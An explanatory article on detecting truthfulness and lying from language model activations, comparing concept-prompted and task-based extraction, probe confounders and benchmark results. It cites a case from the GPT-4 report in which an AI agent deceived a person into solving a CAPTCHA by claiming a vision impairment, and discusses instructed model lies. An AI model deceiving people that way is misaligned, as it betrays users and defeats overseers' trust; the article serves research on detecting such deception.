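# Task-based and concept-prompted extraction of truthfulness representations from language model activations

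## Background: activations, probes, and the difference between truth and honesty

Task-based extraction and concept-prompted extraction are two ways of looking inside a language model for signs that a statement is true or that the model is lying. A language model is a neural network that computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers record some of these activations, look for a pattern that correlates with truth or lying, and use it as a detector. In concept-prompted extraction, they record activations while the model judges how much of a named concept, such as truthfulness, a text contains. In task-based extraction, they record activations while the model performs a behaviour, such as speaking under an instruction to be dishonest, and compare them with activations from a reference condition. *Representation Engineering* (Zou,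 Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods.

This research has a practical motive, because models sometimes produce falsehoods that they apparently have the information to avoid. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which an agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have a vision impairment. That agent had written its plan in a scratchpad that anyone could read. A detector that uses the model's activations would be useful when a model leaves no such record.

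### Activations and probes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Truthfulness", for example, may become "truth", "ful" and "ness". Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The two models in Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. In models of this kind, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Information about a whole sentence can therefore appear only at the sentence's end or later, so the choice of token matters a good deal.

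A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Most probes in this field are linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the weights were 1 and −1, a true sentence with activation (3, 1) would score 2 and a false one with activation (1, 2) would score −1, so a threshold of 0 would separate them. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers call this projecting the activation onto the direction. A reading vector is a direction produced by an extraction method. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until they separate the labelled examples as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark favour a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation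 of the false statements from that of the true ones.

Either recipe will use anything that differs between the two groups of examples. For simple statements that place a city in a country, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A probe trained only on those statements might detect likely text rather than truth. A property that correlates with truth in the training data, as probability does here, is a confounder. When "not" is added to the statements, the correlation becomes −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

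Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. For example, if three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which suits research better than practical use, where someone has to decide what score should trigger an alarm. A detector can rank answers well and still misclassify them at a threshold chosen on other data.

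A value under 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank examples in the wrong order. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites below-chance scores of 0.374 for prompted deception and 0.261 after a form of reinforcement learning. Flipping the sign of a detector that scores 0.261 raises its score to 0.739, so the information is still there, and the low score is not evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The paper points to a confounder in the probe's training data. If all the training examples come from contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are always the same, so the data can't determine which one the probe has learned.

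### Truthfulness, honesty and lying

Zou and colleagues take their definitions of truthfulness and honesty from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for the statements AI systems make. *Truthful AI* defines a truthful system as one that states S only if S is true, and an honest system as one that states S only if it believes S. It calls a system undeluded if everything the system believes is true. Honesty guarantees truthfulness only when the system is also undeluded.

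A model can give a false answer and still be honest. Suppose every document in a model's training data placed Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town that Azaria and Mitchell use as an example, in Niger. If a user asks where the town is and the model answers "Niger", it is sincerely repeating an error. Zou and colleagues call this a capability failure and distinguish it from dishonesty, in which the model does not faithfully convey what it believes. A second model, trained on correct data, might also answer "Niger", but to mislead the user. Checking the answers against an atlas would show that both are false, but not that only the first model was honest.

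A statement can also be dishonest but true. On the most common definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the speaker must believe the statement is false, but it need not be false. So if the model with the bad data answers "Morocco" to mislead a traveller, it lies even though the answer happens to be true. A perfect lie detector would flag this answer, even though a perfect detector of falsehood would not.

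Philosophers disagree about what else a lie requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no definition is universally accepted, and the article *Lying and Deception* describes a dispute over whether a liar must intend to deceive. The dispute matters here because a model told to answer a question incorrectly may reply that Paris is in Egypt. Marks and Tegmark class such a reply as compliance rather than deception, which seems right, because the person who typed the instruction is unlikely to believe the answer. Yet such instructions are the easiest way to get a model to "lie" in a laboratory, and task-based extraction relies on them.

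Another question is whether a model has beliefs at all. Evans and colleagues thought this was unclear for the systems of 2021, and they defined an AI lie without reference to belief, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. They said that a good way of ascribing beliefs to a system should predict what it does in situations where it acts competently, and that the beliefs should correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. A probe can be read as an attempt to meet the second requirement.

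Some falsehoods don't fit the two-way division in Zou and colleagues well. A model writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens. Once it has written that Tiztoutine lies in "the republic of", the name "Morocco" no longer fits, and the model continues with "Niger". Azaria and Mitchell give this as one reason why a model may generate a falsehood that it would afterwards classify as false. The division would seem to count this as dishonesty, because the model has no false belief, but "lie" is too strong a word for it.

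### Prefilled text and contrast pairs

Text is on-policy when the tested model generated it. It is prefilled when someone else wrote it and inserted it as the model's reply, so that the model processes it as its own words. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses prefilled training data in which the same factual statement appears as the model's reply twice, once after a system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation) that calls for honesty and once after one that calls for dishonesty. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses prefilling differently for one probe. It follows the model's reply with the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the answer, and applies the probe to the activation at the final token.

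Prefilling lets researchers hold the words fixed while they vary the surrounding context, but the model did not generate those words. Its activations over a supplied sentence may not resemble its activations when it generates a lie itself. Only a test on such on-policy lies can show whether they do.

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one property. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's cancels much of what they share, such as topic and wording, and leaves a difference that depends on the property varied. Researchers can vary the truth of the text by answering the same question once with "Yes" and once with "No". They can also put an honest or a dishonest instruction before the same statement, which changes the instruction but not the statement's truth. The differences from these two kinds of pair may not point in the same direction.

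### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is wrong and nobody can supply the right answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, therefore uses no labels. It takes a yes-no question, forms a contrast pair from the two possible answers, and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

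(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 for both would meet this condition, so the second term rules that out by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. The method also subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe does not just detect which word came last.

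A test with misleading prompts made the method interesting. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy barely changed (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This suggested that a model's activations could still encode the Correct answer when its output was wrong. The evidence comes from one model, though, because the prefix did not mislead most of the others. Logical consistency also does little to single out knowledge from other features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats a later objection that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent feature in the activations may be something other than knowledge.

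In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used labeled data again. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, from chemical elements to companies, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not show that truth lies along a single direction. Despite the paper's title, it also did not detect lying in the sense above, because the labels recorded whether a sentence was factually true, regardless of who had written it.

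A text predictor may represent truth because doing so helps it predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to call the claim an old misconception, so a model that registers the falsehood predicts the next words better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a related mechanism in a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly.

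By autumn 2023 there were doubts about the early probes, some of which failed on simple sentences containing "not". In October, Marks and Tegmark responded by testing deliberately plain statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary. They presented each statement alone, without asking the model to rate it or instructing it to lie, which we can call statement reading. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, a result that a shared topic can hardly explain. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, however, that such uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

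### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues, who had published earlier in the same month, named the wider field representation engineering. It studies whole patterns of activation, whereas mechanistic interpretability, the main rival programme, tries to reconstruct a network from its neurons and the connections between them. They model the contrast on two views in neuroscience, which explain cognition either by connections between cells or by the activity of whole populations. Their extraction procedure, linear artificial tomography (LAT), also follows brain imaging. Researchers design a task that should elicit the activity of interest, record that activity, and fit a linear model to it. *Representation Engineering*, a plain-language summary from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the authors worked, compares it to an MRI scan.

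The programme aims to read high-level properties such as honesty or power-seeking from a model's activations, and to control those properties by changing the activations. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still divides the field into reading and control. Researchers pursue both in the belief that they can make progress on safety now, without first working out all of a network's internal mechanisms.

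To read representations, Zou and colleagues separate concepts from functions. A concept, such as truthfulness or utility, calls for declarative knowledge, the kind a person uses to say whether a story is plausible, and they elicit it by asking the model a question about the text. A function, such as lying, is something the model does. It calls for procedural knowledge, the kind a person uses to make up a plausible story, and they elicit it by giving the model a task to carry out. In their work on honesty, they treated truthfulness as a concept and honesty as a function, so the two resulting vectors differ both in the property they are meant to track and in how the researchers extracted them. Comparing the vectors directly requires accounting for both differences.

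Researchers still have to choose between training a probe on activations from a model judging truth and on activations from a model lying. Each approach rests on a different guess about which reveals more about lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. One uses a single contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", while the largest training set has 129,776 responses. Another approach in that comparison combines judging and lying, on the hypothesis that a lie stands out more when the model has to evaluate what it has just said.

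## How the two extraction methods work

Concept-prompted and task-based extraction both use linear artificial tomography (LAT), a three-step procedure that returns one reading vector per layer, but they use different prompts. Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 examples usually worked. The fitting is almost identical for the two methods and doesn't refer to truth or lying, so what a reading vector detects depends mainly on the prompts and on where researchers record activations.

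### Concept-prompted extraction: the rating prompt

To extract a representation of truthfulness, Zou and colleagues ask the model to judge an answer. Their prompt begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They use the model's activations at that point, because computing whether the answer is true would help it predict the next word, such as "high" or "low".

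For example, two copies of a prompt about which country Tiztoutine is in are identical except that one contains the answer "Morocco" and the other "Niger". The two final activations should differ in whatever the model computes about truth, but they will also differ in whatever it retains about the two countries.

Zou and colleagues ask the model for a rating rather than just having it read true and false answers. They report that examples which clearly differ in some concept don't always produce clearly different activations, and that asking about the concept helps. Their direct evidence concerns utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is. When they gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scenarios without the rating prompt, the resulting vector was much less accurate. This supports using the prompt for truth only indirectly, since Marks and Tegmark found truth directions by having models read statements,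 without asking for a rating.

The wording above is for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. For ARC, a set of school science questions, Zou and colleagues instead asked for the probability that the answer is correct. For WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, they asked for the probability that a scenario is plausible. For CommonsenseQA, they asked smaller models about correctness and larger ones about plausibility. The "truthfulness direction" is therefore a family of directions from related questions. A falsehood that sounds reasonable could well score higher on a plausibility direction than on a correctness direction.

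The questions and answers that go into the prompt don't need truth labels. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues tried three small sets: fifty examples from ARC, five that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B generated with varying degrees of truthfulness, and the benchmark's six sample questions, each with an added false answer generated by the same model. They think that, besides being convenient, working without labels avoids annotators' biases, which would become a serious problem if a model's knowledge ever exceeded theirs.

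By default, Zou and colleagues record the activation at the last token of the prompt. They also tested the word "truthfulness", which spans three tokens, so researchers have to pick one or average them. The word occurs twice in the prompt. In chat models, only the second occurrence is useful, because the first comes before the answer and its activation cannot contain information about the answer. Encoder models such as DeBERTa process text in both directions, so for these Zou and colleagues cut everything after the answer and use the first occurrence. When a user's message hinted at a particular answer, results from the concept word were mostly more robust than those from the last token, though not in every case with the largest model.

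The collection step can be written as an equation. Let T(s) be the rating prompt with example s filled in, and let h(x) be the activation, at some chosen layer, of the last token of a text x. For a set of examples S, the researchers collect

A = { h(T(s)) : s ∈ S }

Each example contributes one activation per layer, so fifty examples give fifty.

### Task-based extraction: the instruction to be dishonest

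For honesty, Zou and colleagues use the user message "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and fill in a factual statement as the model's reply, without asking the model to judge anything. They then run the same statement with "a dishonest" in place of "an honest".

All the statements are true and come from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, so the lie detector is trained without any false statements. In the dishonest condition, the model processes a true sentence as its own words while playing a dishonest person. Because the words are the same in both conditions, any difference between the activations must come from the instruction or from how the model treats the words in light of it.

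To extract the representation of a function, Zou and colleagues usually compare a task that requires the function with a reference task that doesn't. For honesty, they instead used prompts for dishonesty as the reference, to make the two conditions easier to separate. As a result, the comparison has no neutral point. The vector would look the same whether the instruction to be honest barely changed the model's usual state and the instruction to be dishonest changed it a great deal, or both changed it equally in opposite directions.

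Accounts of the exact wording differ. The appendix to the March 2025 version of the paper has "an honest/a dishonest". According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the original probe used "untruthful", and a later replication changed it to "dishonest". The printed template may differ from the code the researchers ran. Zou and colleagues also used "Give an untruthful answer" in a separate steering experiment, so the two are easy to confuse. The default pair in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has a third wording, "a deceptive person".

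"Untruthful," "dishonest" and "deceptive" aren't interchangeable. A deceptive person, for example, may mislead people with carefully chosen truths, without being untruthful. Whether a model reacts differently to these words has to be tested, but prompts clearly matter. Across 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Many of those pairs differed by far more than one word, so the figure doesn't show how much replacing "untruthful" with "dishonest" would affect performance.

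Zou and colleagues record activations at every token of the reply, on the reasoning that a model has to keep being honest, or dishonest, each time it predicts a token. Let q be the instruction or question in the user's turn, a the reply, |a| its number of tokens, and a(k) the reply cut off after its k-th token. T⁺ is the prompt with the experimental instruction (be honest) and T⁻ the prompt with the reference instruction (be dishonest). The researchers collect two sets:

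A⁺ = { h(T⁺(q, a(k))) : (q, a) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |a| }

A⁻ = { h(T⁻(q, a(k))) : (q, a) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |a| }

The shortened replies don't need to be run separately, because in a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at the end of a shortened reply is the same as the activation at that token in the full reply. A twelve-token statement therefore contributes twelve activations to each set from one pass through the model, whereas a rated answer would contribute only one.

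Both methods can be applied to the same concept, so truthfulness doesn't have to be paired with the rating prompt or honesty with the instruction. Zou and colleagues used both methods to extract morality and power. For morality, the rating prompt asks the model to consider how acceptable an action is, and the instruction tells it to pretend to be a highly moral or immoral person. The vectors from rating prompts could be used to monitor the model's judgements about scenarios, but those from instructions were better for tracking its own inclination to act immorally or seek power. By analogy, instructions should also be better for finding a model's inclination to lie, although results about morality and power are weak evidence for this.

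### From activations to a direction

LAT subtracts one activation in each pair from the other to cancel what they have in common. In task-based extraction, researchers subtract the activation at a token in the dishonest condition from the activation at the same token in the honest condition. In concept-prompted extraction, they subtract the activation for one rated example from the activation for another. Ideally one example has a true answer and the other a false one, but Zou and colleagues found that random pairs also worked.

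They normalise each difference, which keeps a few unusually large ones from dominating. For two rated examples this gives

D = normalise( h(T(s₁)) − h(T(s₂)) )

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. If the differences average zero, the first principal component is the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

Σ (D · v)²

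where the sum runs over all pairs and D · v, the dot product, is the projection of D onto v. This v is the reading vector.

PCA returns the direction along which the differences vary most, and with random pairs that could easily be something other than truth. Suppose truth contributes +1 or −1 to an activation, and topic contributes +2 or −2 along another direction, independently and equally often. Half of the random pairs differ in truth, by 2, so the average squared difference across all pairs is 2. Half differ in topic, by 4, so the average there is 8, and PCA returns the topic direction. If the rating question tripled the contribution of truth, the truth differences would grow to 6 and their average square to 18, and PCA would return the truth direction. Normalising the differences brings these averages closer together but doesn't change their order. When researchers use unlabelled pairs,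 they therefore need the rating question to amplify truth. Task-based extraction depends less on this amplification, because both members of a pair have the same topic, so its contribution largely cancels.

There is a technical trap here. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every difference were honest minus dishonest, their shared part would end up in that average and disappear, and the shared part is exactly what the researchers want. So Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference and give PCA

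(−1)ⁱ (A⁺ᵢ − A⁻ᵢ)

for the i-th pair. The shared part now points one way in half of the inputs and the opposite way in the other half. It averages out to zero, survives the subtraction, and shows up as variation. This probably also explains why they found that shuffling the rated pairs before subtracting increased the variation that the PCA directions captured.

PCA cannot determine which end of the direction means "true", since v and −v give the same sum of squares. Researchers settle the sign by checking scores against labelled examples. In task-based extraction, they already have the labels because they know which instruction they gave. In concept-prompted extraction, they need answers they know to be true or false. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues used 25 ARC examples alongside the first set of stimuli and five further model-written examples alongside the second. For the third set,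 they reused the benchmark's sample questions.

They used the same labels to pick the best layer, so their description of the method as unsupervised applies to how each direction is fitted but not to the finished detector. A 32-layer model has 64 combinations of layer and sign, and five examples provide little evidence for choosing among them.

Choosing a layer is also difficult for task-based extraction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a rule that picks the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions in Llama 3.3 70B, the rule would have chosen layer 4. The researchers instead used layer 22, which did best on a separate set of deceptive role-plays. The rule can go wrong because the probe is trained to tell which of two instructions came before a statement, and a model may carry that information long before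 it computes anything resembling an intention to deceive.

To score new text, researchers record an activation, normalise it with the parameters from training, and take its dot product with v. In concept-prompted extraction, they first put the answer into the rating prompt, so scoring takes a separate pass through the model after the answer is complete. They can also score answers written by a person or another model this way. With the honesty vector, they can score each token of a reply as the model generates it, using the same vector at every position in a layer. The lie detector in Zou and colleagues computes a dishonesty score for each token by reversing the sign of its honesty scores and summing them over the middle 20 layers.

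### An illustration with two features

An invented example with only two features shows how the two vectors differ. In it, each activation is a pair (t, d), where t is +1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false, and d is −1 if the prompt contains an instruction to be dishonest and +1 otherwise. Real activations have thousands of numbers and are not laid out so neatly, but the algebra is the same.

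In concept-prompted extraction, no prompt contains an instruction to be dishonest, so d is always +1. A true answer has activation (1, 1) and a false one (−1, 1). Their difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) once normalised. For a candidate direction v = (x, y) with x² + y² = 1, each pair of one true and one false answer adds x² to the sum that PCA maximises, and pairs with the same truth value add nothing. The sum is largest when x is 1 or −1 and y is 0. The sign is chosen using a few labels, and the reading vector is (1, 0).

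In task-based extraction, every statement is true, so t is always +1. The honest condition gives (1, 1) and the dishonest condition gives (1, −1). Their difference is (0, 2), which normalises to (0, 1). Each pair now adds y², and the reading vector is (0, 1).

The dot products with these two vectors are as follows. A low score means that the detector raises the alarm.

| Reply | Activation (t, d) | Score on the truthfulness vector (1, 0) | Score on the honesty vector (0, 1) |
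|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, no instruction to lie | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Lie told under instruction | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| True answer despite an instruction to lie | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Falsehood with no instruction to lie | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Both vectors detect lies the model was instructed to tell, so each would have an AUROC of 1 on a test containing only honest truths and instructed lies, even though they measure different things. Their results differ only in the other two cases. The honesty vector wrongly flags true statements the model makes despite being instructed to lie, and it misses false statements the model makes without such an instruction.

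If the extracted direction d recorded only the words in the prompt, it would be useless for detecting lies. Anyone who can read the prompt already knows whether it contains an instruction to lie, and the lies that worry people are mostly ones that nobody requested. Task-based extraction is useful only if the instruction also changes something inside the model that changes when it lies without being told to. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets the instruction pairs as capturing an intent to deceive, which would meet this condition. The training data can't establish this interpretation, because any such intent in the data always occurs together with the instruction. For the same reason, when Zou and colleagues report that their honesty vector classified over 90% of held-out examples correctly, the figure measures how well the vector recognised the instruction and is little evidence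 that it detects lies.

Concept-prompted extraction instead assumes that the rating prompt still draws out an accurate judgment of an answer when the model has just given that answer in order to mislead. The illustration also makes the method look better than it is in one respect, because it treats t as the actual truth of the text. The model can only supply what it takes to be true, so a sincere error, such as placing Tiztoutine in Niger, will probably score as truthful. That score is correct if the method is meant to detect lies, but not if it is meant to detect falsehoods in general.

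### A third feature, and why later probes drop the last tokens

The honesty prompts also vary whether the text complies with the instruction, which the two features leave out. A true statement complies with an instruction to be honest and violates an instruction to be dishonest. Let c be +1 when the text complies and −1 when it doesn't, so that c equals t times d. Since the training statements are all true, t is 1 and c equals d. The difference in (t, d, c) within a pair becomes (0, 2, 2), and the reading vector mixes honesty and compliance equally.

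If honesty and obedience each have a weight of 1, a truth told under an instruction to be honest scores 2, and a truth told in defiance of an instruction to lie scores −2. A lie told under instruction scores 0, because the model is dishonest (−1) and obedient (+1). Such a detector would rate the lie as more honest than the truth told in defiance.

Later work avoids part of this by leaving out the end of each statement. The equation in Zou and colleagues runs to the last token of the reply, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes both their probe and its replication as excluding the last five tokens. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* does the same, and its example cuts a sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal to "The blue whale is the...". The stated purpose is to keep the probe from detecting whether the fact is literally true.

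Truth alone couldn't help the probe, because each statement appears under both instructions. But the match between the statement's truth and the instruction, c, could help. An unfinished sentence is neither true nor false yet, so t and c are both 0 and the members of the pair differ only in d.

Cutting a fixed number of tokens can't guarantee this. For example, "A whale is a mammal that lives in the ocean" still makes a true claim after losing its last five tokens. A more thorough remedy is to use equal numbers of true and false statements, so that the honest instruction is followed half of the time and violated the other half. A probe that learns from labels then gains nothing by relying on c. The training facts in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* include both true and false statements.

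### Later variants

Most later probes still use a linear direction but change the examples. Many also replace PCA with logistic regression, which uses the labels directly. Labeling takes no extra work when the model is instructed to be dishonest, because the researchers wrote the instructions. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, whereas logistic regression finds a direction that separates the two groups, even if the difference between them is small.

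Statement reading has two forms. In the original form, the model reads a bare statement and researchers record activations at the statement's last token. The version for chat models in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* has a user ask for a fact, supplies a true or false statement as the model's reply, and records activations at the marker that ends the model's turn. That marker is the same in every example, so the token itself doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. However, a false reply also fails to follow the user's request, so compliance again becomes a possible confounder.

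Role-play with an incentive drops the explicit instruction to lie. A character in a short scenario has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the probe learns to predict whether the model's reply is honest. This is closer to the lies a detector should catch. But the scenario now changes along with the honesty of the reply, so researchers lose the tight control they had when the same sentence appeared in both conditions.

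Follow-up questions combine parts of both methods. In the version that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* replicates, researchers use a system prompt to instruct the model to be honest or deceptive, ask it about a city's location, and then ask "Did you lie?" They record activations at the "Yes" or "No" that the model generates. They use an instruction to produce the lie, as in task-based extraction, and then ask the model to judge it, as in concept-prompted extraction. Unlike the rating prompt, which is about the truth of a text, the follow-up question is about the model's own conduct.

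Two further designs use the largest and smallest training sets. In the largest, the two examples in each pair share a system prompt and user message and differ only in the reply. The reply either repeats or contradicts information in the system prompt, so "true" here means "in agreement with the prompt". The smallest uses a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and subtracts the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes". Its developers found that this direction unexpectedly worked better in reverse. With only one pair, it is unclear whether the direction represents deception or some other difference between answering yes and answering no.

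The table below shows how honest and dishonest examples differ in the main variants. The last column uses t and d from the illustration, but d now covers any reason to deceive that the context provides.

| Variant | Positive example | Negative example | Where researchers record | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement reading | A true statement | A false statement | Last token of the statement, or the end-of-turn marker in chat form | t |
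| Concept rating | A true answer inside the rating prompt | A false answer inside the same prompt | Last token of the prompt, or the word "truthfulness" | t |
| Instructed dishonesty | A statement after an instruction to be honest | The same statement after an instruction to be dishonest | Every token of the statement, usually without the last five | d (and compliance, if the statement is complete and always true) |
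| Role-play with an incentive | An honest reply from a character with a reason to tell the truth | A deceptive reply from a character with a reason to deceive | Tokens of the reply | t and d, along with the scenario |
| Follow-up question | "Did you lie?" after an honest answer given under an honest instruction | "Did you lie?" after a false answer given under a deceptive instruction | The model's "Yes" or "No" | t and d, and possibly the word "Yes" or "No" itself |

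## Accuracy on questions and statements with known answers

The simplest test of a reading vector is whether it scores known true answers above known false ones. Zou and colleagues began with this test in 2023, applying their concept-prompted truthfulness vectors to TruthfulQA, where models of that time often chose popular misconceptions over correct answers.

### TruthfulQA

In MC1, the hardest form of TruthfulQA, each question comes with several answers, only one of which is correct. Zou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer with LLaMA-2-Chat models. Standard scoring picks the answer with the highest probability, according to the model, of following the question. The second method asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". The researchers gave the steps evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 and averaged them, weighted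 by the probability the model assigned to each step. For example, if a model split its probability equally between "Neutral" (0) and "High" (2/3), the answer scored 1/3. The third method was LAT, with a reading vector from each of the three small sets of examples described earlier.

The latest version of the paper, from March 2025, gives these accuracies in percent:

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
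|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Verbal rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, ARC examples | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, benchmark's sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

The verbal rating is the fairer comparison for LAT, because both methods prompt the model about truthfulness and differ mainly in whether researchers read its words or its activations. On average LAT scores 10 to 14 points higher, but much of that difference comes from the smallest model, where the gap is 23 to 27 points. With the 13B model, LAT ranges from slightly worse than the verbal rating to 4 points better. Accuracy with vectors from ARC examples also had a standard deviation of about four points between runs, so for that model these vectors did no better than asking for a rating.

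Zou and colleagues take the similar results from three sets of examples as evidence that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness. The similar accuracy is some evidence for this, but two vectors can each reach 60% accuracy with different questions correct, so it doesn't establish that they are the same direction.

They also conclude that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, with models knowingly giving answers that differ from what they internally represent as true. They suggest that larger models may be less honest, because standard accuracy is no higher for the 70B model than for the 7B model, while the accuracy of verbal ratings nearly doubles. This seems too strong. Standard scoring measures how probable an answer is as text, and a misconception that many people repeat is probable text. A larger model that imitates human writing better could show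 the same pattern without trying to mislead anyone. The table does support the claim that activations can contain information about truth that standard scoring misses.

### Other question sets

Zou and colleagues next compared LAT with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples before it answers, on five question-answering benchmarks with LLaMA-2 models. LAT used the same number of examples as the prompts, from 3 for RACE (questions about a passage) to 25 for ARC. LAT had the higher average accuracy on all five benchmarks, by nearly 11 points on RACE and on OpenbookQA (elementary science questions), about 6 on the harder part of ARC, and under 2 on the easier part and on CommonsenseQA.

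Few-shot prompting beat LAT in two of the fifteen comparisons: the 70B model on CommonsenseQA (78.5% against 75.1%) and the 7B model on RACE (46.2% against 45.9%). On RACE, the few-shot score rose by only 6 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the LAT score rose by 26. Few-shot prompting may therefore have understated what the largest model could do, which would make LAT look better.

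The LAT figures are averages over ten random draws of examples. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of draws gave much lower accuracy because the examples happened to share a superficial feature, which PCA picked up instead of truthfulness. A researcher who extracts a vector from a single draw could get one of these draws, and would need labelled examples to notice.

Zou and colleagues compared LAT with the contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues on DeBERTa. LAT averaged 82% accuracy over six datasets, and contrast-consistent search averaged 69%. The gap was largest on COPA (90% against 61%), where the task is to pick the likelier cause or effect of an event, and smallest on QNLI (70% against 68%), where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. These tasks concern plausibility and relevance at least as much as truth. Zou and colleagues took the scores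 for contrast-consistent search from the original paper, which used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rating prompt from the effect of how LAT fits a direction.

### Whether the question itself helps

Zou and colleagues saw the drop in accuracy without the rating prompt on a utility task, where the last-token vector in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B was about 80% accurate with the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide more direct evidence about truth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They presented the same statements to a model in two ways. In one, the model read only the statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the other, "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and "Answer:" after it. This is close to a rating prompt, although it asks for a verdict rather than an amount.

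Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of their statements were about cities and countries, and others were equations with one, two or three operations. Training on equations and testing on cities is a demanding check because the two share almost no wording. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements when the model only read them. This rose to 1.0 when the model had to judge them. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly when the model only read the statements but reached 0.96 when it had to judge them.

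The extra words alone probably did not cause the improvement. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with one of two control prompts, "Read the following sentence." or the nonsense "Green table running bright.", transfer between tasks was similar to that for plain statements. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:" from the end, the resulting directions were close to those from plain statements. So the question seems to matter mainly when the model is about to answer it, which fits the reasoning behind the unfinished sentence in Zou and colleagues' rating prompt.

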